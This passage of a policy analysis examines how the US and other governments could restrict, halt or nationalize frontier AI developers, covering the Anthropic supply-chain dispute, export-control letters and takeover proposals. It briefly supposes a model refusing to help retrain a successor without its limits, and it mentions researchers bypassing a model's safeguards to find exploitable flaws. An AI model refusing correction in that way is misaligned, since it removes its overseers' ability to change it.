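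The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, and had kept using the model. The firm worries that merely disagreeing with the Pentagon could now count as a risk. This seems a fair reading of part of the opinion, though the majority could also point to actual refusals.

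On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and in November it was still waiting for a decision (Krumins, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but the split between the two courts and the dissent make this one somewhat more likely to succeed.

The exclusion is narrower than the publicity suggested. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that a contractor must remove Claude from work on a defence contract once a contracting officer tells it to in writing. The contractor may still be free to use Claude in unrelated commercial business.

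Hegseth issued the designation seven days after his ultimatum. He did not give Anthropic the advance notice that the 2018 act requires, an error that the D.C. Circuit later called harmless. That court took more than six months to rule on the designation, so a developer can't count on the courts to settle such a dispute during a crisis. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within days, but two courts may give different answers, as they did in Anthropic's case.

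The dispute also shows that excluding a developer does little to compel it. The Pentagon punished Anthropic but did not get Claude on the terms it wanted, and its own contractors had to remove a model they relied on. Anthropic kept training models and announced Mythos about five weeks after the designation. The Pentagon has since won a broad legal interpretation under which ordinary safety limits can count as a supply-chain risk, which gives developers that want military contracts a reason to weaken those limits.

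### The letter of 12 June

Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department normally publishes a rule for everyone, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, with immediate effect, by sending it an "is-informed letter". This worked faster than any other instrument the government used on a developer in 2026.

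Amazon was reportedly the source of the warning that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Amazon may well have acted out of concern for security, but it was not a disinterested source, because it had invested in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models while also building its own.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter to Anthropic that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, wherever that person was. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

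The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but companies that run online services usually don't know their users' nationalities. Many requests also come from a business customer's software, such as a coding tool that an American and a Canadian share, or from an automated agent that works for both. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, and it switched off both models for everyone.

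Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. But American companies that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it without warning because of a rule that wasn't aimed at them. The letter also barred any foreign nationals among the engineers who best understood the safeguards from using the model they needed to repair. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that officials had not sent it detailed written support for their concerns.

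The government then reopened access in stages:

- **26 June:** A second letter allowed Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed off.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

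Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. For four days, chosen organisations could use the more dangerous version while the public couldn't use the safer one. There is a case for this, since the organisations were defending critical infrastructure. But the government had not published such a plan beforehand, and customers could not have predicted it.

The legal basis was new and had several weak points. Mayer Brown doubts that a model counts as controlled technology merely because it is powerful, since the letter named no controlled item that the model is needed to develop, produce or use. The department had also stated in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

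The letter also relied on a provision against helping foreign military intelligence, which covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign person. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside. The department ended the restrictions after 18 days, so it may never have to defend its legal theory fully in court, and the next developer to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

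Such a letter takes effect at once, so in a crisis officials could use it to cut off foreign users of a hosted model on the day they learned of a danger, but it would not prevent access to a model whose weights were already public.

### Voluntary testing and informal approval

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary testing. An executive order is an instruction to the government's own agencies. It can create duties for a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power.

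In May, Trump considered a compulsory review but dropped it after calls from industry figures. He might have lost in court if he had insisted on it, but no judge had to decide the question.

After the June letter, developers had a good reason to cooperate voluntarily. When OpenAI limited its release of 26 June at the government's request, it also gave officials the names of the first partners. It called this a "short-term step". By mid-July the White House was deciding which companies could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic needed the government's approval for its list of Project Glasswing members, and OpenAI needed it for its similar programme, Daybreak.

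The White House said that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. Both accounts could be partly true. Nobody had published an order requiring approval, but a company that had watched the government shut down Fable 5 would think carefully before refusing.

The approvals go through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse at the Treasury Department where industry, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies work together to find and repair software flaws (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Industry associations say Gold Eagle depends on the legal protection that a 2015 law gives companies sharing information about cyber threats. That law also expires on 11 December.

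An informal arrangement is quick, and officials can change it without rewriting a rule. It is also hard to challenge, because a company that has agreed to a request has no order to contest in court. If a developer refuses, though, the government has to use a formal power, and a court may reject the export-control theory. The reported arrangement also does not cover training.

### Emergency economic powers

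The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The transactions have to involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents mostly use the act for sanctions, which can take effect the same day.

In an AI crisis, a president could use the act to freeze a foreign company's access to American cloud computing or to block a foreign investor's payment. Using it against an American company training a model in Texas would be much harder. Government lawyers might point to the developer's foreign shareholders and to the risk of foreign spies stealing the weights. The developer would answer that the government was really worried about the model, which is American.

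The Supreme Court weakened such arguments in February 2026, when it struck down the core of the tariffs that Trump had imposed under this act. The act also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would probably argue that they are informational materials too. No court has settled that question, and weights differ from typical informational materials because people run them more often than they read them.

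### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. The Patent Office issues a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The order lasts a year at a time and can be renewed without limit. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison, and one who suffers a loss because of the order can ask for compensation. Several thousand of these orders are in force.

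This would be a strong power over AI research if developers patented their most important methods. Mostly they keep those methods as trade secrets, and someone who never applies for a patent gives the Patent Office nothing to review. A secrecy order also restricts disclosure, so a developer could generally go on using its own method in-house. (Nuclear weapons are different. American law treats certain information about their design as secret from the moment someone produces it, whether or not the government had any part in the work.)

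### Taking property with compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In principle, the government could take a copy of the weights, a data centre or a whole company. The amendment does not itself authorise any taking, so a president would still need a statute. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

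A separate law allows the government to use a patented invention without the owner's permission, and the owner can then sue for payment. This would be of little use to an agency that had no copy of the weights if the developer did not provide one.

If Congress passed a statute authorizing a taking, the government might act quickly, but the dispute over compensation could last for years. Courts usually award market value, which would be hard to establish because nobody has ever sold a frontier model outright. The valuation would also depend on how a court treats the model's danger. If a model is worth a great deal because it can break into protected computers, courts might not let its owner sell it.

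### Which instruments reach training

| Instrument | Order to supply | Order to restrict access | Order to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Priority order** | Yes, for existing products | No | Only by taking the chips for other work |
| **Allocation power** | Perhaps, on new terms | Perhaps | Perhaps, by allocating the data centre |
| **Export-control letter** | No | Yes, but legally doubtful | Only indirectly, by excluding foreign staff |
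| **Emergency economic powers** | No | Yes, where foreigners have an interest | Doubtful |
| **Supply-chain exclusion** | No | Only in government work | No |
| **Invention secrecy order** | No | Stops disclosure of the invention | No |
| **Taking with compensation** | Yes, if a statute allows it | Yes, as the new owner | Yes, as the new owner |

The best precedent for a halt order is from October 1942, when the War Production Board ordered gold mines it considered inessential to close so that miners and machinery could move to copper and other metals the war effort needed. The board relied on a wartime power to allocate materials and facilities, whose wording was close to that of the Defense Production Act. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation.

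A government lawyer could cite the case to argue that the president may allocate a data centre away from a training run. The argument would be more convincing if the government actually needed the chips, because the board closed the mines to free workers and machines for use elsewhere, not because it objected to gold. An order to stop training would aim to prevent the product from existing, which would be a strange use of an act about defence production.

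The government could also take some of the chips with a priority order to the cloud provider. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the government takes 40,000 of those chips for 30 days. If progress is proportional to the number of chips, the run loses 40% of 30 days' work and finishes 12 days late. That delay might be long enough for a round of talks. To stop the run, the government would have to take all the chips, and a judge would want to know what it was using them for.

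Export controls could slow research too. The June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and developers hire many of their researchers from abroad. If those researchers could not access the newest model, their American colleagues would have to do their work or leave it undone. The effect would vary by company and would shrink as AI systems, which have no nationality, did more of the research.

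Officials would most likely ask the developer to stop and mention their formal powers only if it hesitated. Rozenshtein made the same point about Hegseth, who did not need to win in court as long as the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour, though the threat failed to do so. A company might respond differently if it believed a war was close, but a government can't promise a rival in advance that the company will.

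### Representative Lieu's bill

Congress could fill the gap with a statute on shutdowns, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed one, the AI Kill Switch Act. Under Jackson's framework, a president who ordered a shutdown authorized by such a law would be in the strongest position. The law's usefulness in an AI crisis would depend on whether it covers models still in training, because a president could not use a power to switch off deployed systems to stop a training run inside a company.

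The bill had not become law by the November elections. Democrats won both chambers, according to projections collected in Keller's *Trump and the outgoing Congress face a Dec. 11 deadline*, but Republicans control Congress until January. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse, and Lieu would have to reintroduce it.

His party's majority may not be enough, because Trump opposes slowing AI down and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 votes in a full Senate. The same projections give the Democrats 54 Senate seats, with two more races leaning their way. But Trump could change his mind after a frightening incident.

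The outgoing Congress also has little time. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that Congress has to deal with government funding and a long list of expiring laws by 11 December, and that the annual defence bill has stalled in the Senate. Extending the Defense Production Act is the more urgent task, because if it lapses, the president loses even the powers it already gives him.

If Congress considered giving the president the power to halt training runs and clearly voted it down, a president who halted one anyway would be in a weaker legal position than before the vote. The Supreme Court cited a similar vote when it ruled against Truman. A bill that runs out of time is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants.

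### What the European Union can order

The European Union set out its powers in advance in its AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself. If it finds a problem, it can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

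The rules are strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ basic computing operations, a level that frontier models easily exceed. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach this level. This can happen before training ends, so the Commission may learn that a large model is being trained without learning what it will be able to do.

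The Commission would probably take longer to have an effect than the 12 June letter did, because it may first have to gather information, evaluate the model and hear the developer's side. But developers know the procedure in advance and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Because the rule concerns the European market, a developer could also comply by blocking access there, without checking each user's nationality. Location is easier to check than nationality, although users can disguise it.

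The act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If an American developer kept its strongest model in-house, or sold it everywhere except Europe, the Commission could not order the developer to stop training it. The Commission's main influence on training is financial, because a developer may hesitate to spend billions on a model it can't sell to Europeans.

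## Whether governments would take developers over

A government that can't legally order a developer to stop training might consider taking the developer over. Nationalization transfers a company, or its models and computers, to state ownership. Soft nationalization leaves the owners in place but gives the state a growing say in what the company does. People who predict that governments will "take over" AI can mean either. The difference matters in a crisis because taking ownership requires more legal authority, more money and probably more time.

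### The argument for a takeover

The best-known prediction comes from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build superintelligence. He thought that start-ups could not protect such a powerful technology from Chinese spies, and that no president would leave it to them. He compared the project to the Manhattan Project, but he did not expect soldiers to seize the companies. He thought developers would more likely join the project and work under government direction, much as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon.

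During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence, according to Futurism. He added that this didn't look very likely on the current trajectory.

The argument that a government would take developers over, whether or not they agreed, has four premises:

1. Private decisions about advanced AI will become too risky for the state to tolerate.
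2. Milder measures will not reduce the risk enough.
3. A takeover would give the state control of the capability.
4. The state could complete the takeover in time.

A takeover succeeds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only a 24% chance. But a president could order a takeover that then fails. Whether he orders one depends on what his advisers believe about control and timing, and in a crisis they may not have time to check those beliefs.

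### Whether private control becomes intolerable

The Cairo Review describes four kinds of event that could push the US government towards controlling developers very closely or owning them. Milder versions of three had already happened by November 2026.

| Trigger | Closest event by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| **A model crosses a recognised danger threshold** | Mythos in April; Astra in September; Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its automated research threshold |
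| **Officials lose sight of important work** | Anthropic told investors that it had itself noticed an acceleration late |
| **The military comes to depend on a model** | In February, Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems |
| **A shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough** | None publicly known |

None of these events led to a takeover. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Trump has kept testing before release voluntary and has not imposed a strict mandate on the industry. The Cairo Review's argument is probably about worse events, so this doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that officials will tolerate a good deal before they consider ownership.

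People who fear AI also don't necessarily support a government takeover of its developers. In late November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the politicians who responded, wanted Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but she did not ask for government ownership.

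A government takeover would help only with dangers that depend on who makes the decisions, such as a company publishing weights that officials wanted to keep secret, or guarding them badly. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that superintelligence built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". If he is right, it would go just as wrong in a government laboratory, because the danger lies in the technology.

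Trump's main aim is to stay ahead of China, so a developer's decision to pause could well be the one he would not tolerate. If the leading American developer stopped work during a confrontation and refused to restart, some of his advisers would probably want the government to take it over to speed the work up.

### Whether milder measures would fail

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that governments would rarely need to take ownership of AI developers to address security concerns. Officials could instead place permanent inspectors inside a developer, appoint members of its board, approve its large training runs, or restrict its customers. Cheng and Katzke expected the US government to combine such measures as its concerns grew, and thought these would be enough in nearly every scenario.

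The Cairo Review expects a similar progression in three stages. The government would start by requiring information, such as test results and incident reports. It would then require permission for some training runs and releases. After that, developers would do part of their work in secret government programmes, and officials would direct some of the developers' computing power. The government would seriously consider taking ownership of developers only if all this failed, or after a crisis.

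The United States went through these stages out of order in 2026. Officials restricted access to Fable 5 in June, while reporting to the government was still voluntary. The Cairo Review also says that Anthropic had engineers working inside the National Security Agency on operations against China, which belongs to the last stage before ownership. This suggests that a government in a hurry uses whichever measure is available.

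The largest gap in the milder measures is that no American statute plainly lets the president stop a training run. But a takeover would also require a new law, and a law permitting halt orders would cost far less and would probably attract more votes. A legislator who only wants to stop dangerous training therefore has little reason to prefer a takeover.

Developers themselves are offering some of these measures. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would have regulators block the release of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman thinks these thresholds are outrageously high. They also apply only to release, so a developer could keep training a model it was not allowed to sell.

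An order to halt might not be enough if officials suspected a developer of training in secret, or of guarding its weights so badly that a rival would soon have them. Physical control of the buildings would help in those cases. Orders are also weak when the government wants a developer to build something better, because unwilling staff can obey and still do poor work. A takeover may not solve that problem, since the same people would have to do the work.

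### What a government could seize

A government with the model weights, enough chips and a few competent engineers could run a developer's current model. Whether that amounts to control depends on what the government wants the model for.

| Aim | What the government needs | What a seizure would probably achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop the work** | The data centres and every copy of the weights | A good chance of success, if no hidden copy exists |
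| **Use the current model** | The weights, chips and some engineers | Success for some months, until other models overtake it |
| **Build the next model** | Willing researchers, their methods and many more chips | Much less certain, though automation could change this |

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* gives the fullest account of the last problem. Its author, jhallard, spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer. A steel mill has a known method for making steel, but no developer has a reliable recipe for the next frontier model. Researchers choose settings for a training run on incomplete evidence, find that some experiments work for reasons nobody understands, and remember which ideas have already failed. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without writing it down, so officials who seized every document would still lack it.

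jhallard imagines a conflict in which the government forces Anthropic to remove Claude's refusals. The staff comply, but they stop working late and write more paperwork to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people resign within a month. Their colleagues have to take over systems they don't know well, and the delays spread to other projects.

The most important researchers can often afford to resign, because many are already rich and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Hiring good people also doesn't guarantee a good team. Meta offered top researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by jhallard's account it had still not caught up with the leaders in early 2026.

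The scenario is invented, but employees can act together quickly. In 2023, it took only days for nearly all of OpenAI's staff to threaten to leave. Employees might behave differently if they thought war was close, or if they had wanted the government to step in. Many leading physicists joined the atomic bomb project willingly because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A president who seized a developer after a dispute over surveillance could expect much less help.

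#### Foreign staff and security clearances

A government that took over a developer would probably classify its most sensitive research. Staff would then need security clearances, which the United States normally grants only to its own citizens. Many researchers at the American developers are foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's June letter showed how a security rule can deny such people access to their own employer's model.

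Suppose 200 people hold most of a developer's know-how, and 80 of them are foreign. If half of the 80 can't get clearance to continue and a tenth of the remaining 160 resign, the project loses 56 people, or 28% of the group. The clearance rules account for 40 of those losses, which would happen even if nobody objected to the takeover.

The government could make exceptions, as it did for foreign employees of Anthropic within two weeks of the June letter. It could also pressure researchers by renewing visas quickly for those who join the project and slowly for others. In jhallard's view, threatening researchers' right to work could be one of the most damaging things the government did. Some of those who left might go home and work for a rival developer, taking what they knew with them.

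#### Computers that belong to someone else

A government that nationalized a developer such as Anthropic would acquire contracts with cloud providers rather than computers, which belong to other companies. It could order the providers to continue service, but it would still depend on their engineers. It might also have to take on very large bills, because developers have promised to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power and expected new investors to supply much of the money.

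Those investors could withdraw as soon as they feared a takeover. In jhallard's scenario, they do so before the government has seized any chips. Officials then have to guarantee the developer's debts to protect the cloud providers, and they demand board seats in return. This gives the government a large say over the company, but customers and staff are already leaving.

#### How much disruption a lead can absorb

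Early in 2026, jhallard estimated the American lead over China at about seven months. If a takeover of all the American developers halved their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 14 months. If the government took over only one company, another American developer would probably overtake it.

The government might make up some of the loss by pooling several developers' chips. Pooling their research would be harder, because an improvement that works with one company's model may not work with another's. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies, starting with a pilot. He argues that it could be more secure and less threatening than a purely national project. He also says that such institutions may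 take years or decades to build, so a government could not set one up during a crisis.

#### How automation changes the balance

The staff's power to resist may not last. If AI systems do more of the research, a developer will depend on fewer people, and senior managers will make most of the remaining decisions. Governments can investigate managers, replace them or hold them personally liable. A developer run by 15 executives, with much of its research automated, would resemble an ordinary defence contractor, jhallard suggests. A patient government might therefore gain control without driving away the people it needs.

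This is the strongest reply to the claim that developers cannot be seized successfully. It also means a takeover could become practical at about the time automated research makes officials most afraid. But the core researchers may be the last people AI can replace. And if a model trained to refuse certain military tasks also refused to help build a successor without those limits, the government would still need people who knew how to retrain it.

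### Whether a takeover could be quick enough

The closest modern precedent for a quick American takeover is the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies that owned or guaranteed close to half of the country's home loans. During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a law that let a regulator take control of them. President Bush signed it on 30 July, and the regulator used it 38 days later, on 6 September. The regulator replaced both chief executives, and the Treasury received the right to buy 79.9% of the shares.

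That takeover was fast because Congress had already acted, the boards agreed, and the employees could continue fairly routine work. None of these conditions is certain to hold in a takeover of an AI developer. By the formula used earlier for deliberation, the best models' time horizon would grow by about 24% in 38 days at today's speed of research. If research ran five times as fast, the horizon would nearly triple in the same period.

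No comparable law exists for AI developers. The closest proposal in Congress is a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. As a draft, it gives officials no power to seize anything. The Cairo Review describes this language as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right.

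Asking Congress for such a power would also warn the developers. During weeks of debate, a company that opposed a takeover could copy its weights to another country or publish them, and researchers could leave. Some of this might be illegal, but courts could not bring published weights back. A president could avoid the warning by acting without Congress, but would then face the same objection Truman faced when he seized the steel mills.

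Buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $2.5 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year. In November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), and were discussing a similar figure for Anthropic before its listing. The government could save money by taking only the model weights and some computers, but the staff would then have even less reason to help it.

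These obstacles make a sudden American nationalization unlikely, though a quick takeover of one data centre is easier to imagine. A president could send officials to guard the building and argue about the law afterwards. That might stop a training run for a few weeks, even if a court later ordered the officials to leave.

### What games and scenarios add

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI, teams playing governments and technology companies respond to one another's moves over several rounds. In 2024, its facilitators published observations from 43 games. They found that races between the teams were destabilising and that players had trouble reconciling corporate and national interests, a conflict that would come before a government takeover.

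The fictional scenario *AI 2027* includes a debate about nationalization. After China steals an important model, some of the president's advisers want to take over the leading developer. Others warn that this would damage the company that keeps America ahead. The president decides to tighten the security terms in the company's government contract, which fits the argument for soft nationalization well.

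Exercises like these can show which options people consider and where their plans conflict, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a takeover is, because the players risk nothing and the designers choose the crisis.

### Public ownership for other reasons

Much of the talk about public ownership in 2026 was about who should receive the money from AI, or what should happen if the developers ran out of money, and had little to do with a crisis between states.

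On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. A company that reached $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50% in its own stock, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. A 5% yearly dividend would be about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

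Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders also has safety in mind, saying in Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* that the American people must be able to slow AI down. But commissioners who learn about a training run from the company's own reports could easily be too late to stop it.

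Trump's interest in public shareholdings was at first financial. In early June he spoke of a "partnership with the American public", and his officials held preliminary talks with AI companies about shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares for children's savings accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national investment fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

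In July, Altman suggested that OpenAI and other leading developers each give the US government a 5% stake. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* describes this as partly an attempt to remove political obstacles for OpenAI. The government already took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but it received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would not let officials stop a training run.

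Owning shares could even make the government slower to act. At OpenAI's November valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $62 billion. If a halt order cut the company's value by a fifth, the government would lose more than $12 billion on paper, or $125 billion if it held half the shares. A president who believed the danger was real should accept such a loss, but his advisers would have one more reason to doubt the warning.

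In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) supports limited public stakes in AI companies as a way for the companies to gain legitimacy. He wants the stakes held in a separate fund with few voting rights, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once could protect a company it ought to restrain. This is sensible advice for sharing wealth, but the same limits would make the shares nearly useless to a government in a crisis.

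The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people abroad would not trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government. He compares this to American distrust of the Chinese technology company Huawei (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Developers that lost foreign customers would have less money for research.

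In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full and partial government ownership. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that if the government held a stake, officials would start choosing companies and technical approaches for political reasons. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general rules. His conclusion is unsurprising because the institute favours free markets, but his concern about political choices also applies to Aschenbrenner's project. His argument is weaker against a short emergency seizure, where the government would not be trying to run an innovative business.

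#### Taking over failed companies

In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months. Schneier and Sanders proposed that, if investors gave up on the two companies, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and run their computers like a public utility. Staff would have to accept civil-service pay or leave.

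Investors have become more cautious since then. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut its plans after AI shares fell. Investors still put in $15 billion, even though the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

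If a developer collapsed, the government could take it over more cheaply and with less resistance from the owners. Some researchers might welcome a public employer, but the pay cut that Schneier and Sanders propose would make it hard to keep the best ones while richer companies were hiring.

Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take the AI companies without paying. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few owners, and thinks the public's right to rule itself is at stake. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but that law no longer includes a power to requisition property. Even if it did, the Constitution would require payment, so a president could not carry out his plan alone.

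| Proposal | Main purpose | Control it would give in a crisis | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bernie Sanders's stock tax** | Sharing wealth, with some concern for safety | Votes that could block decisions, but slowly | Introduced in June; AFP gave it "virtually no chance" |
| **Altman's 5% stakes** | Sharing wealth and easing political pressure | Very little | Early talks reported in July; no deal announced; would need Congress |
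| **Schneier and Nathan Sanders's public laboratories** | Saving useful work if companies fail | Full control, if the staff stayed | An essay; the companies have not failed |
| **Ackerman's confiscation** | Ending private power over AI | Full control of property, if the courts allowed it | An article |
| **Blackburn's reference to nationalization** | Preparing for superintelligence | None by itself | Draft bill; not law |

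### How China steers its developers

China's government can exert a great deal of control over a developer without owning it. The Cairo Review calls this state steering and argues that it makes formal nationalization less necessary than many Americans assume.

Chinese officials can use several kinds of pressure together. The Communist Party has organisations inside large private companies and can use them to make its wishes known. A developer has to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public, so officials can delay a product they dislike. The state also funds large computing centres and can decide which projects use them. State-owned companies are important customers, and a developer that ignored official priorities could lose their business. A Chinese developer may therefore follow a suggestion that an American developer would challenge in court.

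Clear public examples of government orders to named AI developers are rare, partly because officials often give guidance in private, but the methods governments use are better documented. In April 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and now also develops AI models. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. It gave the state a voice and a source of information inside the company for far less than buying it would have cost.

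Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after officials had urged it to wait. Two days later China's internet regulator opened a security review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange within a year, without the government having to nationalize it. Chinese AI executives will remember the case, even though it did not involve a frontier model.

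Steering developers has drawbacks for the state too. Chinese developers need talented researchers who could work elsewhere, contact with scientists abroad, and enough freedom to try ideas that officials don't understand. The Cairo Review notes that official plans promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. Those promises suggest officials know they could lose people by giving too many orders. A nationalized developer with plenty of chips could still fall behind if its best staff left or had to wait for approval before each experiment.

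The Cairo Review lists conditions under which Beijing might go further. A developer could become indispensable while refusing guidance, for example, or move too much of its computing abroad. A serious accident, political unrest or a confrontation over Taiwan could have the same effect, as could evidence that an American developer had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private companies with their own aims. Even then, according to the article, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, direct instructions and control over computing power, and take ownership only if these failed.

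A Chinese takeover would probably face less delay than an American one, since no court is likely to stop it. Keeping unwilling researchers productive would be about as hard as in the United States. Beijing could also be unaware of some models, because its registration rules apply to services for the public and exempt models that a company develops only for its own use. Officials can ask about such models at any time, but they first have to know that the models exist.

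## How a rival government reads a company's actions

An American official who discovered a Chinese company's in-house model would probably assume that Beijing knew about it, and might also assume that Beijing had ordered it. Both assumptions could be wrong. A Chinese official could make the same mistake about an American company. Political scientists have studied this mistake since at least the 1960s, mostly in cases where the people acting without orders worked for a government.

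### Centralization bias

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) offers 14 hypotheses about how governments misread one another. The ninth, centralization bias, is that people tend to see what others do as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is".

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, blamed this partly on ignorance. Officials rarely know how another state makes its decisions. They see the finished policy but not the arguments that led to it, so they look for a rational plan behind it, even though they know no such plan would explain their own government's policies. They also dislike admitting that an event doesn't fit their theory, so they stretch the theory to cover it. Jervis mentions that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to think the other party was more disciplined.

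In the late 1880s the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each therefore thought the other was answering its friendly policy with hostility. There is even more room for this error with AI developers, because Washington gave its agents in Samoa instructions but gives a developer none for most decisions.

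Jervis returned to the subject in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *preception and misperception in IP* (Yuqi, 2021), a set of reading notes on the book, records two special cases. States outside an alliance overestimate its unity more than its members do, and hostile groups overestimate each other's unity. American developers compete fiercely for customers and staff, but a foreign official who sees their chief executives endorse the same slowdown or sign the same White House accord could take them for a bloc.

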